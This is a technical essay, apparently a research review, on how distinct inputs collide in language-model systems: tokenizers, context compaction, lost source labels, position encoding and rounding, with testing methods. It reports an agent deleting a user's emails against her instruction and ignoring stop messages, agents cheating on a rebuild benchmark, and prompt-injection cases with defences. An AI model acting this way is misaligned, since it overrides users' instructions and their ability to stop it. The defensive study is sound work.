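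Little of this shows up in common benchmarks. Wadell and colleagues trained 18 small language models of about 25 million parameters, using 11 of the tokenizers, and fine-tuned them on 13 tasks. They also built their own tokenizer, Smirk, which splits each bracket into its parts and covers the whole SMILES standard with only 165 tokens. Models with Smirk did about as well on MoleculeNet as models with the usual one-token brackets, and better on tmQM. SPE and APE did worse than the usual scheme overall, so very frequent unknown tokens do show up in test scores.

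The result on MoleculeNet is unsurprising, because the benchmark has few unusual brackets, so these collisions add little to its error floor. A laboratory that works on platinum drugs can learn very little from a good score there. The comparison is also limited because Wadell and colleagues did not tune the training separately for each tokenizer, and some models might have done better with other settings.

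Even Smirk produced an unknown token on one symbol in 2.1 billion molecules. MoleculeNet contains [te], a string the SMILES standard does not allow, for tellurium in an aromatic ring. Tests therefore need examples of what users write as well as what the standard permits.

The study also describes an ambiguity that is easy to mistake for a collision. ChemBERTa uses the same token for scandium, [Sc], and for a sulfur atom next to an aromatic carbon, Sc. The brackets around scandium remain in the sequence, so the model can distinguish the two if it learns to use the brackets.

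### How to check a tokenizer

The first step is to read the model's configuration file. It usually shows which normalization the tokenizer applies, whether the tokenizer changes case, accents or spaces, and whether it falls back on bytes or emits an unknown token. The file is a better guide than the model's paper. Altıntaş and colleagues noticed that the paper on Google's Gemma-2 describes one method of building the tokenizer, while the published implementation specifies another.

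The next test, the round-trip test, encodes a text into tokens, decodes them and compares the result with the original. Unicode has room for about 1.1 million characters, few enough to test them all. Each character is best placed between two letters, so that trimming at the ends of the text does not affect the result. If every tested text comes back unchanged, no two of them collide, by the same argument as for byte-level tokenizers.

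A failed round trip does not prove a collision, because the decoder may have printed a marker that the encoder adds at the start of every text. When a text s comes back as a different text s′, the two can be checked by encoding s′ as well and comparing the tokens. If the tokens are the same, s and s′ are a colliding pair. If they differ, the decoder changed the text, and s may still have a token sequence of its own.

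Testing characters one at a time also misses collisions that involve several. NFC doesn't change "é" or a separate accent, but it merges "e" followed by the accent into "é". Unicode's data files list all such combinations, and each one gives a pair to test. Runs of spaces, tabs and line breaks need tests too.

Ordinary text is a poor test of a tokenizer because it may not contain the inputs that collide. Timor and colleagues ran round trips on the first 100 characters of randomly chosen news articles. The tokenizer of a small model called vicuna-68m failed, while those of GPT-2 and Qwen2 passed. But the Qwen tokenizers do have collisions because they apply NFC. English news articles rarely contain separate accents, so the test had little chance of finding these collisions. According to Gastaldi and colleagues, a tokenizer that merges two texts can in theory still allow a perfect model of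 the training data if one of the two never occurs there, but only an exact tokenizer allows this for every possible set of texts.

The third step is to group the characters that produce the same tokens. Under NFKC, one group contains the ordinary 5, the raised ⁵, the lowered ₅ and the circled ⑤. A tokenizer with an unknown token puts all characters outside its vocabulary in one very large group. The developer can then check which groups contain characters that the model is required to tell apart.

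Finally, the developer should test the notation of the field where the system will work. This includes doses and units for a hospital, indentation for a software company, and charges and spatial marks for a chemistry laboratory. The developer runs each pair of texts that the task must distinguish through the tokenizer and compares the token IDs. If the notation allows too many combinations to list, the developer can follow the coverage test by Wadell and colleagues and try every basic symbol, then each feature that can modify it, then combinations of features. The pairs should start as files in the format that users will send, because the program that reads the files may make the two texts identical before they reach the tokenizer.

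### When a proof is possible

*Finitely Verifiable Segmentation* (Nidhögg, 2026) observes that a finite sample cannot establish a guarantee about every input. For byte-level tokenizers, the decoder provides the proof: it recovers the original input from the tokens, so two different inputs cannot produce the same tokens. A tokenizer with special rules for some field may have no obvious inverse, but an algorithm can still check whether different inputs always produce different tokens if the tokenizer is a finite-state transducer. This is a machine that reads symbols one at a time, has a fixed number of internal states, and writes output as it moves between states.

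Gastaldi and colleagues show that WordPiece, the scheme BERT uses, fits this description because it repeatedly takes the longest matching token and looks ahead only a limited amount. This is less obvious for byte-pair encoding (BPE), the most common scheme today, which starts from single characters and merges neighbouring pieces in a fixed order of priority. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) builds a three-state machine for each merge rule and links them in a chain. *Constructing a BPE Tokenization DFA* (2024) describes how to efficiently build machines that recognize correct BPE output. These machines have fairly few states, although each state may need a very large number of transitions to cover all of Unicode.

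One can test a tokenizer for collisions by running it backwards, with the input and output of every transition swapped. The reversed machine reads tokens and writes text. The tokenizer is injective exactly when the reversed machine never writes two different texts for the same tokens. For example, a machine that lower-cases text writes "a" for both "A" and "a". In reverse, it reads "a" and can write either "A" or "a", so the two texts collide.

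Whether a transducer can produce two different outputs for one input is a well-studied question, and according to *Approximate Problems for Finite Transducers* (2025), a program can answer it in polynomial time. *Symbolic Manipulation of Code Properties* (2015) gives an algorithm that also returns an example of an input with two different outputs. For a reversed tokenizer, these outputs are a pair of colliding texts. The algorithm starts by building a larger machine that follows two runs of the original transducer on the same input.

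*On Functionality of Visibly Pushdown Transducers* (2010) restates a 1975 theorem by Marcel-Paul Schützenberger that allows such a search to end. If a transducer with m states gives two outputs for some input, it does so for an input of length at most 3m². A reversed tokenizer with ten states that reads one token at each step therefore has a collision within 300 tokens if it has any.

The proof covers only the operations the machine includes, so leaving out the normalizer would make a tokenizer with NFKC look safe. A finite-state machine cannot perform full Unicode normalization, which sorts runs of accents that can be arbitrarily long. A developer can instead take the collisions normalization causes from the Unicode standard and use the algorithm for the remaining steps.

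### Testing the version in use

The same model can have different collisions on different servers. *Inference-Engine Fingerprinting Attacks are Practical* (2026) reports that the programs that run language models differ in whether they apply the NFC normalization that a model's configuration specifies. The two file names with "é" collide on a server that applies it but reach the model as different tokens on a server that does not. Even then, the model may have seen one of the versions only rarely in training.

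A round-trip test on the developer's computer can give the wrong result for the system that customers use. The developer should run the colliding pairs through the deployed software, compare the resulting token numbers, and repeat the test after every update. If a safety filter and the model it protects normalize text differently, they may receive different texts from the same request, so both need testing.

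An algorithm can find some differences between two versions of a tokenizer exactly. Nidhögg describes one that compares how two finite-state tokenizers divide text into tokens and returns a text on which they differ, if there is one. In one example, the first tokenizer has the tokens "ab" and "b", and the second also has "a". The algorithm finds that the token boundaries are the same in every text both tokenizers can process, but that only the second can process "a". It compares boundaries, not token numbers, so it would not detect an update that gave two symbols the same number. Changes to the normalizer also need a separate test.

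## Checking for text cut from the context and for missing source labels

Even a tokenizer that never maps two different texts to the same tokens can only encode the text it receives. In most systems, another program chooses which text the model gets and joins text from several sources into one input. Either step can turn two different sets of source text into the same input.

### How text drops out of the context

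A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can read at once. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied four models with windows of 400,000 to about a million tokens. An agent, a model that carries out a task by calling tools such as a mail program, can fill such a window in one long job because its history includes every email or file it opens.

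The simplest way to make room is truncation, which keeps the most recent tokens and deletes the rest. Some programs report an error when a text is too long, but others truncate it without warning. Suppose a program keeps the last n tokens, and two histories have different beginnings r and r′ but end with the same n tokens k. The model receives k both times, so the histories collide whatever its weights are.

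Most agents now use compaction instead. When the history nears the limit, the program has a model summarize the work so far, then deletes the history and continues from the summary. According to Salle and colleagues, this usually happens at 90 to 95 per cent of the window.

Compaction is harder to analyse than truncation because the model that writes the summary has read the whole history, so two histories that differ in one line may lead to different summaries. If the summaries are the same, and nothing else from the histories remains, the agent has to treat the two cases alike from then on.

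The error bound for two colliding inputs extends to this case. Let d be the total variation distance between the two histories' probability distributions over summaries. It is 0 if the distributions are the same and 1 if they have no summary in common. If no next action is acceptable for both histories, the two failure probabilities add up to at least 1 − d. For example, if the summaries differ only in that one history's summary mentions a certain rule a quarter of the time and the other's never does, then d = 0.25 and the failure probabilities add up to at least 0.75.

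### The instruction to ask before deleting

Suppose one person tells an email agent "Clean up my inbox, but ask before deleting anything", and another tells it "Clean up my inbox, no need to ask before deleting anything". The agent reads the same 2,000 emails for each of them, and the program then truncates the history so that only the emails remain. The agent now receives the same tokens in both cases. Deleting emails without asking would break the first person's rule, while asking would bother the second person with a needless question, which is much less harmful. A developer can therefore reduce the harm by putting a default rule in text that the program never cuts, which tells the agent to ask before deleting unless it can see permission to delete.

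In a similar case in February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her own computer, to suggest which emails to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026), but it started deleting emails anyway. In the same post, Yue wrote that her large inbox triggered compaction and that "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction". Fortune (2026) reported that the same workflow had worked for weeks on a test inbox. A small inbox may never trigger compaction, so weeks of testing on one can miss this failure.

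Fortune reported that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. The explanation is Yue's own, and it does not account for why the agent continued after she sent several messages telling it to stop.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They gave the agent tools to list, read and delete emails, told it not to act without permission, and compacted the history into a summary once it passed 100,000 tokens. They then sent a scripted message asking the agent to continue, without permitting any deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. After compaction, it deleted emails in 30 sessions, and in 28 of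 these the summary had left out the rule about permission.

The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Of the 75 sessions where the rule was missing, the agent deleted emails in 28 (37 per cent) and deleted nothing in 47. It also deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the rule was present. When an instruction is lost, the agent treats a user who gave it the same as one who did not, and the model's default behaviour determines which of them it treats wrongly.

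*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found almost the same rates across seven models and 1,323 runs. The models never broke a rule that the summary kept, but broke 38 per cent of the rules it dropped. The increase in violations was 8.3 times larger for an organization's own policies than for general safety norms. This is probably because models learn general norms in training, whereas a company's rule about refunds may exist only in the context.

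### How often summaries lose rules

Wang and colleagues also inserted 15 different rules into long histories from three kinds of work: chatting, using tools and doing research. With the rule in the first message and a history of about 100,000 tokens, the summaries kept 17 per cent of the rules on average. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none. On longer histories, a single model, GPT-5.4-mini, kept 98 per cent of the rules in one setting and 6.7 per cent in another.

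Summaries can lose more rules when the history is longer, because they hardly grow with it. When Wang and colleagues increased the history from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, the summaries stayed about the same size. On the tool-use histories, the models kept about 90 per cent of the rules at 10,000 tokens and far fewer at 100,000.

Salle and colleagues tested newer models and found that later summaries left out more of the rules an agent had been given. In one benchmark, an agent has to rebuild a program without copying the original, using the internet or basing its work on the original code. On average, 0.92 of these three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. Each summary replaces the last, so a missing rule stays missing unless someone restates it. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6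 left out 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

They also examined 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. The summaries kept 81 per cent of users' instructions, but the losses were uneven:

| Kind of instruction | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | 36.8% |

An agent can often recover what it is supposed to build by reading its own files, but an instruction to leave a folder alone may exist only in the conversation.

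The difference between 17 and 81 per cent is probably due to the models and the material. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller models and inserted rules that had little to do with the surrounding text. But even when the rules occurred naturally in coding tasks, no method they tested kept more than 28.6 per cent of them. A developer can't predict another system's loss from either figure, and so has to measure it for the model, prompt and history length in use.

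Ordinary test scores won't reveal the problem. Salle and colleagues found that more frequent compaction made no measurable difference to task scores for the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to compare. An agent can still finish a program after forgetting that it was not allowed to use the internet. However, an agent that forgets a rule will not necessarily break it. In the program-rebuilding runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so missing rules cannot explain why it started.

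### Keeping rules through compaction

Repeating a rule helps, but not reliably. When Wang and colleagues restated the rule in the first message after compaction, sessions with unauthorized deletions fell from 30 to 13 in 100. Marking a rule as important before compaction made summaries more likely to keep it, but in the tool-use histories at most 38.3 per cent did.

Storing the rule outside the summary works better. Chen kept the exact text of each rule, about 47 tokens, and added it back after compaction. This brought violations back to zero in the main tests, but Chen also reports cases where it fails.

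To identify the rules, Wang and colleagues used a small language model that read each user message and copied any rule into a separate list. The program then attached this list to every summary. The list captured 90 to 95 per cent of the rules. In a test with two possible answers, one of which followed the rule, the share of correct choices rose from about 54 per cent, close to chance, to between 93 and 96 per cent. The method only adds to the list, so if a user withdraws a rule, the agent needs a later entry or message recording the withdrawal.

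Saving the full history to a file lets the agent look up what the summary left out. Salle and colleagues tried this and told the agent where to find the file, but task scores did not improve. The agent can recover a lost rule this way only if it opens the file, and it may have no reason to do so once the rule is gone from its context.

### When the source of a text goes missing

The right response to a sentence can depend on who wrote it. An email assistant should forward a message when its user asks, but not when the request comes from the message itself. The system often has a record of where each piece of text came from, but loses that information when it joins the pieces.

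Suppose the assistant joins the user's request and the email with a space between them. In the first case, the user writes "Summarize this email. Then forward it to Dana." and the email says "The meeting is on Friday." In the second, the user writes "Summarize this email." and the email says "Then forward it to Dana. The meeting is on Friday." The combined text is the same in both cases, but only the first user asked the assistant to forward anything. Joining texts this way is not injective, because different pairs can produce the same result. Similarly, "ab" followed by "c" and "a" followed by "bc" both produce "abc".

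A separator solves this problem if it can never occur in either text, because splitting the combined sequence at the separator then recovers both parts. If users can type the separator or emails can contain it, collisions become possible again.

Chat templates apply this idea. A program uses a template to turn a conversation into one sequence of tokens. The template for Meta's Llama 3, shown in *Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), puts one reserved token before the role's name, such as "system" or "user", another after it, and a third at the end of the message. Reserved tokens have their own numbers in the vocabulary, which ordinary text should not be able to produce. The system role usually belongs to the operator, the company that runs the application. Many templates also have a role for tool output, such as web pages.

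With these markers, the same sentence gives different token sequences in different roles. But some collisions remain:

| Two cases to tell apart | What the model receives | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A user types a sentence, or pastes it from a web page | The same tokens in the user role | Exact collision |
| A program puts a retrieved document in the user's message, or the user wrote the same text | The same tokens in the user role | Exact collision |
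| A user or a web page asked for a deletion, and the summary says only "delete old newsletters" | The same summary | Exact collision |
| A user writes a sentence, or a tool returns it with correct markers | Different tokens | The model may confuse the roles |

Training can teach a model to respect correct markers, but it cannot remove the exact collisions.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models recognize roles by their markers. They put identical passages of web text into different roles and trained a classifier to recognize the role from a model's internal state. Because the passages were the same, the classifier had to learn the effect of the markers. They then applied the classifier to text that was written like a user's message but marked as tool output. The writing style largely overrode the marker in three models, where the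 classifier gave this text an average probability of 79 to 88 per cent of being in the user role.

### Designs that keep the source visible

*Structured queries* combine reserved separators with training. The system in *StruQ* (2024) uses reserved tokens to separate the developer's instructions from the data, and filters the corresponding strings out of the data. It repeats the filtering until none remain, because deleting one string can create another. For example, removing "ab" from "aabb" leaves "ab". Training then teaches the model to follow instructions only in the instruction part. The filter also causes small collisions because it removes "##", which marks a heading in many text files. A document with such headings can therefore become identical to one without them.

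*Segment embeddings* label every token instead of only the boundaries. Wu and colleagues point out that only a few tokens in an ordinary template carry the role, and that this signal may fade in a long text. They added a learned vector to each token's embedding to show whether the token came from the system, the user, outside data or the model itself. On two benchmarks, this raised the average share of tests in which models resisted misplaced instructions by up to 15.75 and 18.68 per cent.

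*Separate embeddings for instructions and data* give a word a different vector in each role. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of every data token by 90 degrees. It splits the vector into pairs of numbers and replaces each pair (a, b) with (−b, a). The new vector is perpendicular to the old one, because a × (−b) + b × a = 0, so every embedding except zero changes. The application has to specify which tokens are data.

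After ordinary training, with no examples of misplaced instructions, the rotation raised the models' scores for separating instructions from data by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points. The average share of instructions in the data that models wrongly followed fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one benchmark and from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on another. Segment embeddings did not consistently improve the results in the same comparison. In a model with segment embeddings, a classifier could identify the roles perfectly at the first layer but did worse at later layers. The rotation preserved the difference better. All these tests used single exchanges, not long conversations.

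In *Origin Is All You Need*, Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026) also changed the attention mechanism, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. They subtracted a large number δ from the attention score whenever a token from the user or the model would draw on a token labelled untrusted. This divides the untrusted token's weight relative to other tokens by e^δ, or about 22,000 if δ = 10. On three test sets unlike the training data, models of 7 to 8 billion parameters followed at most 0.03 per cent of the misplaced instructions. With the change to attention switched off but the source labels kept in the embeddings, they followed between 12 and 98 per cent. In tests designed to defeat the defence, one model followed about 1.5 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent without the defence.

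Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this protection loses useful information, because the model suppresses everything labelled untrusted. In their training examples, only the inserted instruction was labelled untrusted, and the surrounding document counted as permitted. A real application can usually identify only the whole web page as coming from outside. If it labels the whole page untrusted, the model can use little of the page's content, and two pages with different contents may become a near-collision.

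### Whether a model can enforce the boundary

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out its position in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. David C, its technical director for platforms research, wrote that current language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data in a prompt. By contrast, a program can send a database a command and its data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. He thinks developers may never fix the problem as completely in language models. He recommends using ordinary software outside the model to limit what the system can do, and giving a model that reads outside text no more privileges than the author of that text has.

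A theoretical result from June 2026 supports a version of this view. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a standard model gives a token the same embedding whatever its source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the best possible method for guessing the source from a representation has an error rate of

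(1 − TV)/2,

where TV is the total variation distance between the representations of trusted and untrusted text. If TV is 0.9, for example, the error rate is at least 5 per cent. Pant and colleagues conclude that training alone cannot guarantee that decisions such as whether to use a tool will never depend on irrelevant details of how untrusted text is written.

The result is weaker than a proof of exact collisions. The two kinds of text overlap at the level of single tokens because they share an embedding, but a model also receives the markers and the surrounding text. Pant and colleagues assume that the two kinds of text also overlap in the internal states that determine the model's decisions. Their argument about training shows that a finite number of examples cannot guarantee correct behaviour on every possible wording, but not that a particular model must fail.

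The theorem also does not cover designs with source labels that users cannot change, and Pant and colleagues name ASIDE as an early example. With such labels, a word in an instruction and the same word in data are no longer identical inputs. The model can still use the distinction incorrectly, as the remaining errors in the ASIDE tests show, so the NCSC's advice to put safeguards outside the model still applies. A mail program that deletes nothing until the user presses a button protects the inbox whether the agent has lost an instruction or mistaken its source.

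### How to check a system

The first step is to log exactly what the model receives at every call, after truncation, compaction and the chat template have been applied, because this may differ from the conversation on the user's screen. Some providers, including Anthropic, offer compaction on their own servers, so even the text a developer's program sends may differ from the model's input. If the provider does not show the final input, the developer cannot confirm an exact collision and has to rely on the system's behaviour as evidence.

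To test for cut text, the developer can run two histories that differ only in one required instruction and compare the next inputs in the logs. If the inputs are identical, the instruction has been lost. Summaries vary between runs, so the test needs many repetitions. Even if the instruction survives all 100 of 100 independent runs, the true rate of loss could still be about 3 per cent, because at that rate 100 runs would show no loss about 5 per cent of the time.

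The test should place the instruction at several depths, such as in the first message, a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through, and in the last message before compaction. Wang and colleagues found that later instructions usually survived compaction more often than earlier ones, but not in the tool-use histories. The test should use histories as long as those in real use and continue through several compactions.

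The developer should record both whether the instruction remains in the context and whether the agent follows it. A third set of runs without the instruction shows what the agent does by default. If the agent asks before deleting even in these runs, then asking is weak evidence that it still has the instruction in the others. A loss is easier to detect with an arbitrary instruction, such as moving invoices to a folder called "Plum", because the agent is unlikely to do that without being told.

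To test source labels, the developer can send the same sentence as an operator instruction, a user message, a document and a tool result. If two of these produce the same complete token sequence, the system has an exact collision. If the sequences differ, the developer still has to check that the model treats the sources differently. Repeating the test after compaction shows whether the summary preserves the source of each statement.

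The developer should take the list of reserved tokens from the tokenizer's configuration, enter each token's written form as user text and as document text, and inspect the resulting token numbers. No reserved number should appear inside a message. The check has to use the final tokens, because normalization may change the text after a filter has run. If a reserved number does appear, it is usually better to encode the string as ordinary characters than to delete it, because encoding preserves what the user wrote.

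## Checking position, memory and numerical precision in language models

Two prompts can produce the same internal state in a language model even when their tokens differ. Some of these collisions follow from the model's design. Others occur because computers store numbers with limited precision, so a model may distinguish two prompts on one server but not on another.

### Word order and repeated tokens

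Most language models are transformers, which represent each token by a vector (a list of numbers) and update it layer by layer. An attention layer adds to each token's vector a weighted average of vectors from other tokens, and an average does not depend on the order of its terms. If every token can attend to every other and nothing marks their positions, each word therefore gets the same vector in "bank sues hospital" as in "hospital sues bank", however the model was trained.

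Such a model cannot count either. Barbero and colleagues show that it represents "10" and "1100" identically. Suppose attention gives each 1 a strength of a and each 0 a strength of b. In "10", the 1 receives a/(a + b) of the attention. In "1100", the two 1s together receive 2a/(2a + 2b), the same share.

Language models avoid these collisions with a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and with position encoding. A model with both can still confuse inputs that consist only of copies of one token. Rotary encoding, the most common position encoding, changes how much attention each token receives but not the vectors that the layer averages. When all the tokens are the same, these vectors are identical, and so is their average. In exact arithmetic, three copies and five copies therefore produce the same final state, whatever the trained weights are.

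A marker at the start of the text normally prevents this, because its share of the attention can change with the number of copies. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Copying Under Repetition* that in a run of identical tokens, position can affect the output only through special tokens such as this marker, unless the model also encodes position in the vectors it averages. A developer should therefore check that the deployed software adds the marker.

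### The limit of a fixed-size memory

Recurrent and state-space models read a text token by token and keep a memory of fixed size. A memory of b bits has at most 2^b states, so among any 2^b + 1 different texts, at least two leave the memory in the same state. For example, a 10-bit memory has 1,024 states and cannot distinguish all 2,048 possible sequences of eleven yes-or-no answers.

A developer can find b by multiplying out the dimensions of the memory. *SPARE* (2026) describes the memory in current designs as one matrix for each head (a parallel unit) in each recurrent layer, with a size that does not depend on the length of the text. A model with 24 such layers, 16 heads per layer and matrices of 128 × 128 numbers at 16 bits each has a memory of about 100 million bits. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token can carry up to 17 bits, so collisions are unavoidable once the model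 has read about 5.9 million arbitrary tokens.

This limit shows that collisions exist but not which texts collide, and a trained model may lose a required distinction much earlier. But a small memory is enough when a task needs few distinctions. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) considers a task where a number in the text specifies how many positions back the model must look to find the token to copy. A two-layer model can solve it for every input with a memory much smaller than the text, unless the number can be very large. Its recurrent layer stores the latest number, and its attention layer looks back over a limited window.

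### Models that combine recurrence and attention

Many current models are hybrids of this kind. Their attention layers keep a cache with an entry for every token, while their recurrent layers update a memory of fixed size (*Balancing Memory Pathways*, 2026). If even one attention layer can see the whole text, the total memory grows with the text, and the fixed limit of 2^b does not apply. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) shows that the limit does apply if every attention layer sees only a fixed number of recent tokens. The model's configuration file usually lists how far back each attention layer can see.

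Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested what the attention cache and the recurrent memory each contribute in two hybrid models, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. They let a model read a text, deleted one of the two memories, and then asked a question. The models kept 64 to 98 per cent of their usual accuracy at looking up a value or an item in a list when they had only the cache, but their accuracy fell to zero when they had only the recurrent memory.

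When the text included an instruction to answer in a certain language, models with only the recurrent memory kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy at following it. Models with only the cache almost never followed it, although they could name the requested language when asked. Afendulev and colleagues then combined the cache from one text with the recurrent memory from another. In at least 99 per cent of cases, the answer gave the fact from the first text in the language specified in the second.

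With only the recurrent memory, the models also confused related words. After reading a list with "bed", "pillow" and "dream", they tended to report that it contained "sleep". After a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight", they tended to report "sunlight".

Lookup failed even for very short lists, so these errors do not show that the recurrent memory was full. Deleting half of a model's memory also puts it in a situation that never occurred in training. If a provider shortens or compresses the attention cache to save space, the recurrent memory may preserve the tone and topic of a conversation but not an exact dose or file name.

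### Why different prompts almost always give different states

Nikolaou and colleagues prove that, in transformers that attend to the whole text, different token sequences almost surely give different states at the last position. Their proof has four steps.

1. Because the squared distance between the last states of two prompts is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the weights, the prompts collide for all weights or for almost none. In the same way, w² − 3w + 2 is zero only at w = 1 and w = 2, so a randomly chosen w will almost surely miss both.
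2. To rule out "all", it is enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the pair. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, one can switch off the layers so that the last state is just the token's vector plus a vector for its position. If they differ earlier, one can make the last position attend almost entirely to the first difference.
3. The vocabulary and the context window are finite, so there are finitely many pairs. Adding up finitely many sets with no volume still gives no volume, so random starting weights almost surely separate all pairs at once.
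4. A step of ordinary training can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it cannot squash a region that has volume into a set that has none. The probability of a collision therefore stays at zero after any finite number of steps.

*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) shows that the same two possibilities apply at every layer. Either some pair of prompts collides there for every setting of the weights, or almost every setting keeps all prompts apart. In a model with rotary encoding, prompts made of copies of a single token, without a start marker, collide for every setting. The second step fails for them because such a model does not add a position vector to the token's vector.

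Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six trained models. They compared the last states of 100,000 prompts taken from Wikipedia, web pages and code, about 5 billion pairs in all. They counted any distance below 0.000001 as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. For two smaller models, they then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared the results. They found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

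These tests provide little evidence about prompts with long repetitions. Most texts in the first test presumably differed in many places. In the second, the texts in each pair differed in their last token, whose vector feeds directly into the last state, so the model could easily tell them apart.

### Why repetitive prompts become hard to tell apart

The number of repetitions can matter a great deal. People with 35 copies of the sequence CAG in the gene for Huntington's disease do not normally develop the disease, while people with 40 copies almost always do.

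Barbero and colleagues proved that when two sequences differ only by a repeated last token, the representations of their last tokens converge as the sequences get longer. This happens because attention averages over tokens. Attention weights add up to 1 and the scores that determine them are bounded, so each token's weight in a sequence of n tokens shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, and one extra token changes the average less as n grows. The layer adds this average to the last token's own vector, which is the same in both sequences because both end in the same token. The two results are therefore nearly equal, and the same argument applies at the next layer.

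The proof requires position information to fade with distance. Otherwise, the difference between two attention patterns may never fade, as Barbero and colleagues show with scores that alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 in one sequence and 0, 1, 0, 1 in the other. The theorem doesn't give the sequence length at which two states become too close to tell apart. A token that scores 10 points higher than the rest outweighs about 22,000 others, so sharp attention can delay convergence until the sequence is very long.

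The length at which the states converge depends on the text and has to be measured. In Gemma 7B, a 2024 model, about 50 repeated digits were enough, but the states converged more slowly when the digits varied. A comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

More recent work extends the theory. *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (2026) analyses convergence in models with rotary encoding when a block of text is repeated many times in a row. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) proves that, under statistical assumptions about the text, the last state comes to depend only on the current token as the context grows.

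Guo and colleagues proved that rounding can make converging values exactly equal. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, keeps only two to three significant digits. It can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. A program that repeatedly adds 1 in this format never gets past 256. If a model sums its attention this way, then after enough copies of a token, adding another doesn't change the model's scores for the next token at all, however wide the model is.

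Guo and colleagues' proof covers models without position encoding and some versions of ALiBi, a method that lowers the attention to distant tokens. It does not cover rotary encoding. It also assumes that the program adds the terms one at a time and rounds after each, and they leave open whether the result extends to other ways of adding. Many programs add in 32-bit precision, where the same sum stops growing only at about 16.8 million.

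The theorem predicts that a model that has correctly copied a long row of b's will fail to stop if one more b makes no difference to its scores. It writes another b, and then another. Guo and colleagues saw similar errors in current models, which copied random letters almost perfectly but sometimes wrote far too much, or stopped early, when letters repeated. Asked to copy 300 b's, Qwen3.5 produced an answer of 79,984 characters. This resembles the predicted loop, but behaviour alone does not prove that two internal states were equal.

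They also trained small models to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters. Near that length, models with five standard ways of handling position copied fewer than 26 per cent of single-letter strings correctly on average. A new design that encodes position in the averaged vectors copied all of them. It records each position's distance from a marker as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. Two distances that differ by 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 = 5,005 have the same remainders, and the model's accuracy on random strings dropped sharply just beyond 5,005 letters. Designers can therefore calculate in advance where such a model's collisions begin.

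### How both results can be true

Both theorems can hold because two states that differ in exact arithmetic can become equal after rounding. Suppose, for example, that a layer gives all tokens equal attention, and that the last token has the value 1 and all others 0. In a sequence of 1,000 tokens, the average value is 1/1,000 = 0.001. If the last token is repeated, the average is 2/1,001, or about 0.002. Adding the last token's own value gives 1.001 and 1.002. The next number after 1 in bfloat16 is about 1.008, so both results round to 1.

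Exact collisions must exist in 16-bit arithmetic. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the last state consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. The model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows almost 17 bits per token, so there are more sequences of 3,900 tokens than possible last states, and some of these sequences must share a state. Counting alone cannot identify these sequences or establish whether anyone would ever write them.

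A transformer can sometimes recover from such a collision. It has to give both prompts the same next-token probabilities, but its cache still contains the vectors of all earlier tokens, and later tokens can attend to them. A recurrent model cannot recover if its entire memory is the same for two histories.

States that still differ after rounding may be too close to be useful. If two states are a distance δ apart and the rest of the network increases distances by a factor of at most L, the outputs differ by at most L × δ. With δ = 0.001 and L = 10, for example, they differ by at most 0.01. *TIDE* (2026) uses this kind of argument for tokens that a model has rarely seen in training. In a Llama model with about a billion parameters, some pairs of these tokens had similar internal states, and the states for pairs of numbers were still close at the last layer.

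Information that a state contains may also be hard to read out. *Rep2Text* (2025) attempts to reconstruct texts from a single state of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token. Word overlap with the original, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.60 for 8-token texts to 0.36 for 64-token texts. The reconstructions preserved the topic better than the wording. A better decoder might recover more, but the model's own later layers also have to read this state.

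### What compression does

Developers often quantize a model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory. They can quantize the trained weights, the activations (the internal states the model computes for each prompt), or both, and this choice matters for collisions.

| Test | What the test rounded | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolaou and colleagues | Weights | No collisions | No collisions |
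| von Strauss | Activations | No collisions | 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B |

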